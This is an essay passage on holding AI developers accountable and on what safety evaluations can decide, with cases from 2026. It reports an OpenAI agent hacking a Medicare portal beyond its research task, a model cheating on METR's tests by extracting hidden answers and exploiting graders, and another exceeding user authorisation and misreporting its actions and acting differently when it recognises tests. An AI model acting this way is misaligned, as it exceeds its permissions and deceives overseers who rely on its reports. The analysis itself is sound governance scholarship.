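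Tony Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses Bovens's elements to grade six arrangements for governing AI, and rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices as strong. Manufacturers submit evidence before they sell a device, and a public database records injuries and malfunctions. Advisory committees and Congress can ask questions, and the FDA can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. The grades are one person's judgement, and most of the roughly 1,250 devices on the market by early 2025 did a single narrow job, such as reading scans. Still, the FDA's regulation shows that all three elements can work together for some kinds of AI.

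### What must be in place on release day

On this view, the arrangements for holding the developer to account must exist before the release. Bovens calls accountability "in nature retrospective", but it depends on preparations made in advance. It is hard to investigate a failed operation, for example, if the surgeon kept no notes.

Having to answer questions can also improve the decision itself, because people prepare for them. Bovens mentions a Danish parliamentary committee on European affairs. Ministers may have to explain their position to such a committee before they leave for Brussels, and change it if the explanation is unconvincing. He also counts a veto as a consequence that a forum can impose, so accountability can sometimes stop a decision before it does harm.

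A developer is also easier to bargain with before a launch than after it, when both its customers and its income depend on the model. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. A company with commitments that large will find it hard to switch off a popular model.

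Five arrangements seem necessary, the first of which is that a named person must approve the release. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which a decision passes through so many committees that outsiders can't tell who was responsible. A court can avoid this problem by fining the whole organisation, and a parliament can avoid it by blaming the person at the top. Holding each person responsible for their own part is fairer, but it requires a record of who did what. Anthropic's policy already names the officers who sign.

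Responsibility is spread among even more people once other firms build on the model. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, warns of "authority without consequence" and argues that the organisation that authorises an AI agent's action and bears the results should have the final say over it. That makes sense for a bank whose agent approves loans, but it doesn't help a hospital when criminals attack it with a model the hospital never used. Wang leaves control of the most dangerous capabilities with the developer.

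The company also needs a procedure for reporting incidents, with a deadline and a list of whom to tell. Outside investigators need access to its logs, its staff and the model itself, because a published summary contains only what the company chose to include. The company must be able to withdraw the model, which means settling who can order the withdrawal and how customers such as hospitals would manage without it. A developer that publishes the weights can't meet this condition, so it should have to show much more before release. Finally, the company needs a source of money to compensate people the release harms, whether its own funds, an insurer or an industry pool.

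### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. This happened during the company's own testing, so a condition on releases would not have covered it. But it showed how far anyone could make a leading developer answer to outsiders.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

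| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

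OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into the Medicare statistics portal, read parts of the internal program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack.

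A forum can't question a company about a breach it hasn't heard of, and Australia learned of this one late, from OpenAI itself. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the breach, then emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the message a day and a half later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

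The debate went better, in that Kwon flew from the United States to appear in public before a committee of MPs and senators, and apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman declined to appear, but that Kwon made specific commitments, such as searching test records back to November 2025 for other breaches.

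The judgement was harsh but had no legal force. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. Bovens would count the bad publicity as an informal consequence, and it may have helped. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said the company now monitors models in training tests in real time and had told the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. Reporting within 48 hours is far better than 83 days, but it was voluntary and the company could stop doing it.

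The government wasn't entirely open either. A Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement. In November the government published the 18 recommendations of a "rapid review" but not its findings, and it released the emails only after a senator asked for them. A forum can have its own reasons to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, so somebody must be able to question it too.

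### What the law requires

OpenAI told the hearing it would welcome mandatory reporting. In September, after Reuters revealed another incident that OpenAI officials had known about for weeks, the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Several laws now set standards for serious incidents, but they differ greatly in what happens next.

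| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Power to remove a model | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a company that refuses | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
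| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European law comes closest to Bovens's full definition. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, have independent experts test the models, and impose fines. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, while the largest Californian fine for a single violation is about $1 million.

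California's law is stronger on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and the law protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. But it probably wouldn't have required a developer to report something like the Medicare breach. A loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the agent injured nobody. This is a serious gap, because harmless incidents are often the best warning of harmful ones. American aviation has long had a confidential system for reporting near misses, and regulators generally waive the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation.

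Illinois has chosen audits. An auditor can find out whether a company followed its safety policy, which the company's own reports can't establish. But an auditor that the company picks and pays may be reluctant to criticise it, as Arthur Andersen was with the energy company Enron. Someone with power must also act on the findings. Bovens points out that public audit offices usually can't enforce their recommendations and rely on parliament to do so. The state laws could also lose much of their force if Congress overrode them.

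Australia plans to go further than the American states. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", and officials are considering a crime of failing to prevent a model from doing serious wrong. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from punishment. This would weaken the consequences so that the regulator learns more, which is probably worthwhile when it would otherwise know nothing. For now these are only plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations themselves create no duty to report and set no start date.

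The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws. An Associated Press report from that month says it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could be useful, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Common Dreams article calls self-regulation of this kind "tantamount today to no regulation". That is a little too dismissive, since journalists and investors can ask a company whether it has kept a public promise. But the company can refuse to answer, and the accord gives them no power to make it withdraw a model.

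### Complaints from the people affected

All these arrangements rely on officials, who may not notice a harm or care about it. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that people outside an AI company also need ways to challenge its decisions collectively, which it calls public contestability. This requires more than consultation. When Anthropic asked 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, for example, the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. A majority can also overlook a harm that falls on a small group, such as speakers of a minority language.

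Cohen and Suzor think people need the capacity to organise, because one patient who has a bad experience with a medical chatbot doesn't have the time or expertise to fight its maker. They think people also need independent information and a separation of powers, so that those who released the chatbot don't also rule on the complaint. Without official channels, people find unofficial ones, as when activists in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

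*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes that people who think an AI system has harmed them send reports to a single body, which would look for patterns and act when it found one. The proposal is based on the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines, where officials investigate if a symptom turns up more often than usual. A hospital could do the same with software that writes up doctors' appointments. One wrong dose in the notes might be a one-off error, but fifty similar reports could show that the software makes mistakes whenever a patient has to take a drug on a schedule.

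Something like this happened by accident in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that it was encouraging people to stop taking their medication and agreeing with conspiracy theories, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. The complaints worked because the behaviour was widespread and often funny, so people shared examples. Complaints about a fault that affected only a few hundred dialysis patients would probably not have spread in the same way.

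Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, so they reveal little about how any one model behaves. A reporting scheme for one model would reveal more, but its value would depend on who ran it. If OpenAI collected reports about ChatGPT privately, it would learn about its mistakes without having to answer for them. A regulator or a charity could publish the pattern and demand a reply. Even then, people can report only what they notice. No Australian patient could have reported the Medicare breach, and someone denied a job interview because of a biased model may never know that a model was used.

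### Paying for a disaster

Courts can order a developer to pay damages if a victim proves that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Some lawyers would drop the need to prove carelessness for especially dangerous models, because an outsider can rarely work out what happened in a company's laboratory.

Compulsory insurance would apply some of this pressure before the release. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the safeguards, charge more for a risky model and refuse to cover a reckless release. American nuclear power works partly like this. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator must buy private insurance, and after a large accident all the operators contribute to a shared pool. The insurance and the pool together provide roughly $16 billion. The United States also places a small tax on each dose of certain vaccines to fund compensation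 for people injured by them. Those people can usually claim without showing that the manufacturer was at fault.

These schemes work poorly for the worst risks. In the earlier example, a release has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. If the company is worth $50 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their own expected loss is only $5 million, and other people bear the remaining 95 percent. A richer company has more to lose, but its shares would be worth much less after a disaster, when the victims needed the money. According to the Common Dreams article, limited liability makes sense only if someone insures, regulates or compensates for the harms a company can cause, and nobody can compensate for an existential catastrophe.

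Punishment has the same limit. The article suggests making executives personally liable, under civil and criminal law, if they certify a model as safe without due care. The threat of prison might well make a manager read a safety report more carefully. But it would not make her more afraid of a catastrophe that she expects would kill her too, and no court could convict her if everyone died.

As a partial answer, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra for near misses. Suppose the model above also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind that the company could survive. If a court added $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the company's expected bill would rise by $100 million, the whole expected cost of the disaster. The company would then have a financial reason to prevent both. This could work well if smaller accidents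 happen first and a court can estimate how close they came to disaster. However, experts disagree widely about such probabilities, and there would be no warning if a model behaved well until it had the chance to do something terrible.

For the most serious dangers, then, holding the developer answerable has to include giving someone outside the company the power to block the release. Insurance could still help, because an insurer's refusal to cover a model at any affordable price would be a warning.

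### What being answerable can justify

A developer that has to answer for its conduct has a stronger claim to use its own judgement. Similarly, patients let surgeons make decisions that rules can't settle in advance, partly because a surgeon who makes a terrible mistake will have to explain it and may lose her licence. If a new coding assistant makes costly errors, the company can withdraw it, correct the fault and compensate its customers. It may be reasonable to release the assistant without knowing all its effects, provided that the company will find out about the errors and can't ignore them.

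But a developer can't justify an unreasonable danger to strangers by promising to compensate the survivors. A driver with excellent insurance still may not race past a school, and if he kills a child, the parents will not think the insurer's cheque made his driving permissible.

Being answerable for a decision does not show that the developer had the right to make it. Someone who takes a neighbour's car without asking had no right to take it, even if they pay for the scratches. People who think a release requires public permission can therefore welcome audits, fines and compensation without accepting them as a substitute for that permission.

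A forum can abuse its power too. American officials gave Anthropic little chance to contest their reasons before forcing it to shut off Fable 5. Bovens's three elements protect the developer as well as the public, because a forum that must hear the explanation before passing judgement is less likely to punish a company for the wrong thing.

A forum that can block a release also needs a way to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Much of its evidence will come from tests that the developer designed and ran, and it can't determine from the logs how much risk is too much.

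## Whether evaluation results can settle the decision

Evaluators test how dangerous a model is, and somebody decides whether to accept the danger. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that these two steps are hard to keep apart, because how much evidence it takes to call something safe depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

### How sure a developer needs to be

No test proves that a model is safe, so evaluators must eventually decide that the evidence is good enough. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is partly an ethical decision. A factory should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, even if its inspectors sample both in the same way. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic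 bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk.

A developer can make two mistakes. It can release a dangerous model, which causes a loss H, or withhold a safe one, which causes a loss D. Let p be the probability, given the test results, that the model is dangerous. The expected loss from releasing it is then pH, and the expected loss from withholding it is (1 − p)D. Releasing is better if pH is less than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to

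p < D / (D + H).

Suppose the tests leave a 0.5 percent probability that the model is dangerous, and the harm of withholding a safe model (D) is 1. If the harm of releasing a dangerous model (H) is 99, the limit on that probability is 1 percent and the developer may release the model. If H is 999, the limit is 0.1 percent and the developer may not release it, even though the test result is the same. Tests can help to estimate H, since a model that can design a virus could do more damage than one that can only write phishing emails. But they can't determine how many deaths would be as bad as a year without a better coding assistant.

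The seriousness of a mistake also affects how much testing a developer should do. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the same rule to calculate how many test prompts are enough. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at an unacceptable rate or at half that rate, which would be acceptable, and evaluators initially consider the two equally likely. The table shows how many prompts the model must answer without a single harmful response before the developer should release it.

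| Loss from releasing a dangerous model, compared with delaying a safe one | Unacceptable rate: 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as bad | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times as bad | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times as bad | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur reviewed eight well-known sets of test questions, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. That is enough for every entry in the first column, one entry in the second, and none in the third.

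These figures also depend on how likely the evaluators thought it was, before testing, that the model was dangerous. If they had started at 1 percent instead of 50 percent, the number of prompts required in the bottom left of the table would fall from 915 to two. A developer that is confident in its own training methods could therefore follow the rule correctly and test almost nothing. Anyone checking its decision needs to know its starting estimate as well as its results.

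### Reporting the probability and leaving the decision to others

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can stay out of these ethical decisions if they stop declaring things safe or unsafe. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. A scientist's verdict of safe or unsafe may be too lax for the doctor or too strict for the vet. If the scientist just reports the probability that the batch contains live virus, each of them can decide how much risk to take.

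This is good advice for AI evaluators, because a developer must make several decisions about the same model. A 0.5 percent probability of danger might be low enough to give fifty vetted security firms access to the model, but far too high to publish its weights. An evaluator who reports only that the model is "safe" must have one of these decisions in mind, and may not say which. Jeffrey's division of labour would also let someone outside the company make the ethical judgement.

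Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5 percent, and needs enough evidence for that too. Jeffrey answered that she needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. His answer seems right in principle, since people can be fairly confident of something without first settling exactly how confident they are. But whoever writes a report still has to choose a number or a word to express that confidence.

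Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, based partly on the form in which they have to communicate their results. AI developers face a similar choice when they are unsure whether to call a risk "low" or "very low", as Anthropic was with Fable 5. In such cases, it matters whether needless alarm or false reassurance would do more harm.

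Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that values come in even earlier, before there is any probability to report. In a study published in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin and prepared slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many of the rats had cancer. A pathologist who can't tell whether a spot is a tumour still has to classify it. Calling doubtful spots harmless makes dioxin look safer and may lead to rules that are too weak, while calling them tumours may lead to rules that are needlessly strict. An industry-sponsored rereading of the slides in the 1990s helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

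The pathologist could list the doubtful slides separately. Douglas replies that she would still have to judge which slides were doubtful and how doubtful they were, so the same problem arises one step earlier. That is true, but a separate list can still be useful, because a regulator can count the doubtful slides both ways and see whether it makes any difference to the rules. Evaluators can likewise make the important value judgements in their results easier to find, even though they can't remove them all.

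AI companies don't always publish enough detail to show how often a model gives harmful answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier model. Testers gave the model 328 prompts, and four of them, or 1.2 percent, produced something more harmful than a plain refusal. But the testers collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. Kaur thinks the rate per answer matters more, because users receive answers. Someone worried about an attacker who will repeat a question until it works might prefer the rate per prompt. Anthropic could easily have published both rates.

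### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can do

METR (2026) had a much bigger problem of this kind in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives models over a hundred programming tasks and estimates their "50 percent time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. (It isn't how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.)

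METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests used to grade its work. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
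|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

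The best way to count cheating depends on what the figure is for. An employer who wants to know whether Sol can do a week's programming on its own should count cheating as failure, because the software Sol delivers may not work. A government that wants to know whether Sol could bypass security controls has more reason to treat cheating as evidence of skill. METR normally counts it as failure, which is sensible for measuring honest work but could make a dangerous model look weaker than it is.

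METR's difficulty was partly technical, since tasks nobody could cheat on might have produced a single number. Which number METR chose also made little difference to its verdict. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. It also didn't believe that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself.

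But METR reached this verdict by judgement rather than from a score, and OpenAI supplied the other benchmark scores. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Jeffrey's division of labour works best when evaluators can report the probability without permission from the people who want to release the model.

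### Fixing the limit in advance

Someone who wants test results to settle the decision can accept that they involve value judgements and propose making these before the test. A breath test for drivers works this way. In England, the legal limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath. A police officer doesn't have to weigh a driver's wish to get home against the danger to cyclists, because Parliament has already done so. The police have traditionally not prosecuted drivers with readings below 40, to avoid punishing anyone for a small measurement error. Even this simple test required a second decision, about which mistakes to avoid, but the authorities could make it in advance too.

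Regulators of other dangerous industries also set limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators consider the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for risks to places such as schools and hospitals, so a limit can take some account of who bears the risk.

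All these rules limit the risk itself. AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do instead, because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They don't think a risk limit should determine the decision on its own until the estimates improve.

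Companies currently choose most of the thresholds themselves. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies did not seem to have clear limits on the probability and severity of the harm they would accept. That year, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks, but they were allowed to define those thresholds in terms of capabilities. OpenAI's definition of severe harm now has some public backing, because California's law uses the same figures for deaths and damage. But OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how likely such harm would have to be before the company withheld a model.

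To choose that probability, someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on precautions, and what to do when all the estimates are uncertain. A company's staff can make these decisions carefully, but they also have a product to sell. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for them to talk themselves into accepting a risk later. But Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a limit also gives staff a reason to produce low estimates of risk. They conclude that regulators are the most legitimate people to set limits on risk.

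If a legislature or regulator set a threshold, a test could settle whether a developer may release a model under that law. The law would also have to specify how to run and score the test. A ban on releasing models with a time horizon above 50 hours would have allowed Sol's release if cheating counted as failure and forbidden it otherwise. Kaur wants developers to register such choices before they run the test, so that they can't pick the scoring afterwards.

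This is a good defence of evaluations for any danger the limit covers, but it relies on a public body having already decided how much risk people should bear.

### Whether a bad result can forbid a release

A failed test might seem enough to stop a release even without such a body, although passing is not enough to justify one. Similarly, a mechanic who finds that a car's brakes don't work can say that nobody should drive it, but a car with good brakes may still have a drunk driver.

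OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra looks like an example. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but on 28 September it announced that it had shelved the release, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and didn't always tell them accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name.

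However, Jain also said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was better than before at persisting with difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to choose between persistence and staying within limits. Jain explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The tests measured the model's behavior, but OpenAI had decided what behavior was acceptable for release. A company that cared more about finishing tasks could have released the model with a warning on the same results.

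OpenAI did release the earlier GPT-6 Astra, even though that model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In August, when OpenAI could not rule out such capabilities, it expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September it had confirmed the capabilities, a more alarming finding, but it released the model because it thought its safeguards had become good enough. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

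The British government's AI Security Institute also had worrying results for GPT-6 Astra. In its simulations, the model completed 29.2 percent of attempted supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried on after being told explicitly that its targets were out of bounds. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so they don't show that the public version would do the same. Still, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which exceeded its limits in some tests, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for exceeding its limits in others. The company may have had good reasons for treating them differently, but outsiders can't tell from the scores what those reasons were.

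Strictly speaking, an evaluation result alone can't settle whether to release a model. Under the rule at the beginning, the developer needs values for D and H whether the model passes or fails. Someone like Bostrom, who thinks the benefits could be enormous, might release a model that had failed a test most people regard as essential.

When people agree that a certain level of safety is necessary, failing a safety test settles more than passing one. If a release requires adequate safety, a fair distribution of gains and public permission, lacking any one of them is enough to stop it, and no safety test can establish the other two. A test result comes closest to justifying a release when it shows that a model can't do anything dangerous, but a translation system that met this standard might still put thousands of interpreters out of work.

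Failures and passes may also differ in how strong they are as evidence. Kaur shows that the difference depends on how rare the harm is. The common assumption that a single failure is more informative than any number of passes is roughly right for rare catastrophes but wrong for everyday harms. Suppose evaluators use 520 prompts to find out whether a model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 times or half as often. A single harmful answer is then about 26 times as informative as none, because even the worse model would usually get through the whole test without one. But if they want to know whether the rate is one in 100 or half that, finding no harmful answers is more informative than finding one. Exactly one would even suggest that the model was the safer kind, since the worse kind would give about five.

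### What better tests could fix

The simplest fault in current tests is that they are too small. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, a set of 520 prompts has a 59 percent chance of missing it. For rare harms, adding prompts soon becomes impractical. Kaur estimates that even 100,000 prompts can't provide useful reassurance if the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

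Skilled attackers can learn much more from each attempt. Suppose a team of experts gets harmful answers from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Evaluators looking for harmful answers at a rate of one in 1,000 would need a fixed list of about 4,400 prompts to learn as much. But if the team also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. Evaluators can measure the team's skill only by testing it on a model they already know is dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but hardly ever publish how often their testers succeed against them.

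The prompts may also differ from what people send a model in practice. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users, and found that the harmful prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This is limited evidence that the prompts are unrealistic, because attacks should differ from ordinary requests. Evaluators would learn more from a large collection of real attacks, but Kaur knows of no public one.

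Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, 100,000 prompts may reveal little more than 100 would. METR found that Sol reasoned a good deal about being in an evaluation. Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR would be more worried if future models seemed to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The AI Security Institute noted that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced its behaviour. A model might be more likely to attack when it recognises a simulation, because nobody would get hurt.

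Evaluators may be able to deal with this by looking beyond behaviour. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers may increasingly need evidence from inside a model or from its training. METR thinks outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether models are learning to evade its monitoring. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) add in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers judge a plane's safety by the decisions its designers made throughout development, as well as by how it performs in tests. An AI developer could similarly show how it chose its training methods to make deception less likely.

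Researchers might eventually fix all these faults, or at least greatly reduce them. Until then, developers have to decide with the tests they have, and should treat a test that finds no sign of a rare catastrophic risk as only weak evidence that the risk is absent.

### What no test can decide

Even with the exact probability of every outcome, a developer would still have to decide which outcomes are harmful. An explanation of how to pick a lock, for example, helps both burglars and people who have lost their keys. A grader who counts it as harmful will record a higher rate of harm for the same model than one who doesn't. Someone also has to decide which harms to look for. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, the planning stage of risk management determines which kinds of impact get the most attention and whom the organisation consults.

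The developer must also decide whose losses to count. In the earlier example, a company worth $50 billion has a model that could cause a $1 trillion disaster. Suppose that withholding the model, if it is safe, would cost $2 billion in total, including $500 million in lost profits for the company. If the company counts only its own losses, it can accept a probability of disaster of up to about 1 percent. If it counts everyone's, the limit is about 0.2 percent. At a probability of 0.5 percent, the company would gain from releasing the model at other people's expense, and a more accurate test would only make it more certain of that gain.

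Finally, people disagree about how to respond to a known risk. The rule at the beginning multiplies each loss by its probability. For cases where nobody knows the probabilities, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 99 and withholding a safe one would cause a loss of 1. Under Wald's rule, the model should be withheld however small the danger seems. Jeffrey thought this was far too cautious as a general policy. He also thought people would sometimes do well to follow it, but admitted he couldn't say when. It may be right to follow it when the risk is human extinction.

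Häggström warns that small risks add up over a series of releases, so even people who prefer to multiply each outcome's probability by its value may reject the result of that calculation for a single release. Someone has to decide how much total risk to allow across the series and how much of it each company may take. Testing one model can't settle either question.

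## Whether a rival's release changes what a developer may do

Developers who worry about the total risk often conclude that they can do little about it alone, because a competitor would release a similar model if they withheld theirs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the AI race because he believed it would happen even without him. If he is right, a company that withholds a dangerous model gives up the benefits of releasing it without protecting anyone from the danger.

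### The harm a release adds

This argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. It is most convincing when a rival has already acted. Suppose a foreign company has published the weights of a model that finds flaws in banking software. If another developer then offers an equally capable model on its own servers, with filters, attackers gain almost nothing, because they already have a model without filters. Withholding the second model would give banks almost no protection and would deny them another tool for finding the flaws first.

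More often the rival hasn't released anything yet, and the developer has to guess whether it will. Suppose a release would do 100 units of harm, and the developer thinks it 90 percent likely that a rival would cause the same harm anyway. Its own release adds harm only in the remaining 10 percent of cases, so the developer counts only 10 units of harm against releasing.

But the developer should treat the benefits in the same way. If the release would bring customers 60 units of benefit, and the rival would provide 54 of those anyway, the developer can claim only 6. The release still does more harm than good, by 4 units instead of 40. The argument can therefore justify a harmful release only if some of its benefits would otherwise be lost. The most obvious such benefit is the company's own profit.

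Suppose five developers are in this position, and each would earn 15 units of profit from a release. This example leaves out the customers and assumes that the first release does all the harm, which is 100 units. Each developer counts 10 units of harm and expects a net gain of 5, so all five release. Together they have counted only 50 of the 100 units. Their profits total 75, so the world is 25 units worse off than if none had released.

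Each developer may be right about its own effect, because a fifth release adds nothing once the other four are certain to release. The effects of separate acts don't have to add up to their combined effect. A developer can use its 10 units to work out what would change if it alone held back, but not whether all five should release.

This kind of trap is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by going ahead whatever the others do. A company that cares only about its profits is in that position, and only a law or a penalty will stop it. A company that also counts the harm to everyone else would prefer to hold back if the other four did, because its release would then cause all 100 units of harm. To do so, it needs only good evidence that the others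 are holding back.

### The chemist and the bandits

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with small children, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to take the job. He also thought this answer left out the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and not just for how things turn out.

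Anthropic's defence of its own existence resembles the advice that George take the job. Amodei argues that a company that builds AI carefully can make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist. This is a stronger claim than that its models make no difference, but it depends on the careful company displacing a careless one or changing how it behaves. Displacement works poorly against misuse, because an attacker will choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Unlike George, a leading company can also make its rivals work faster, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field.

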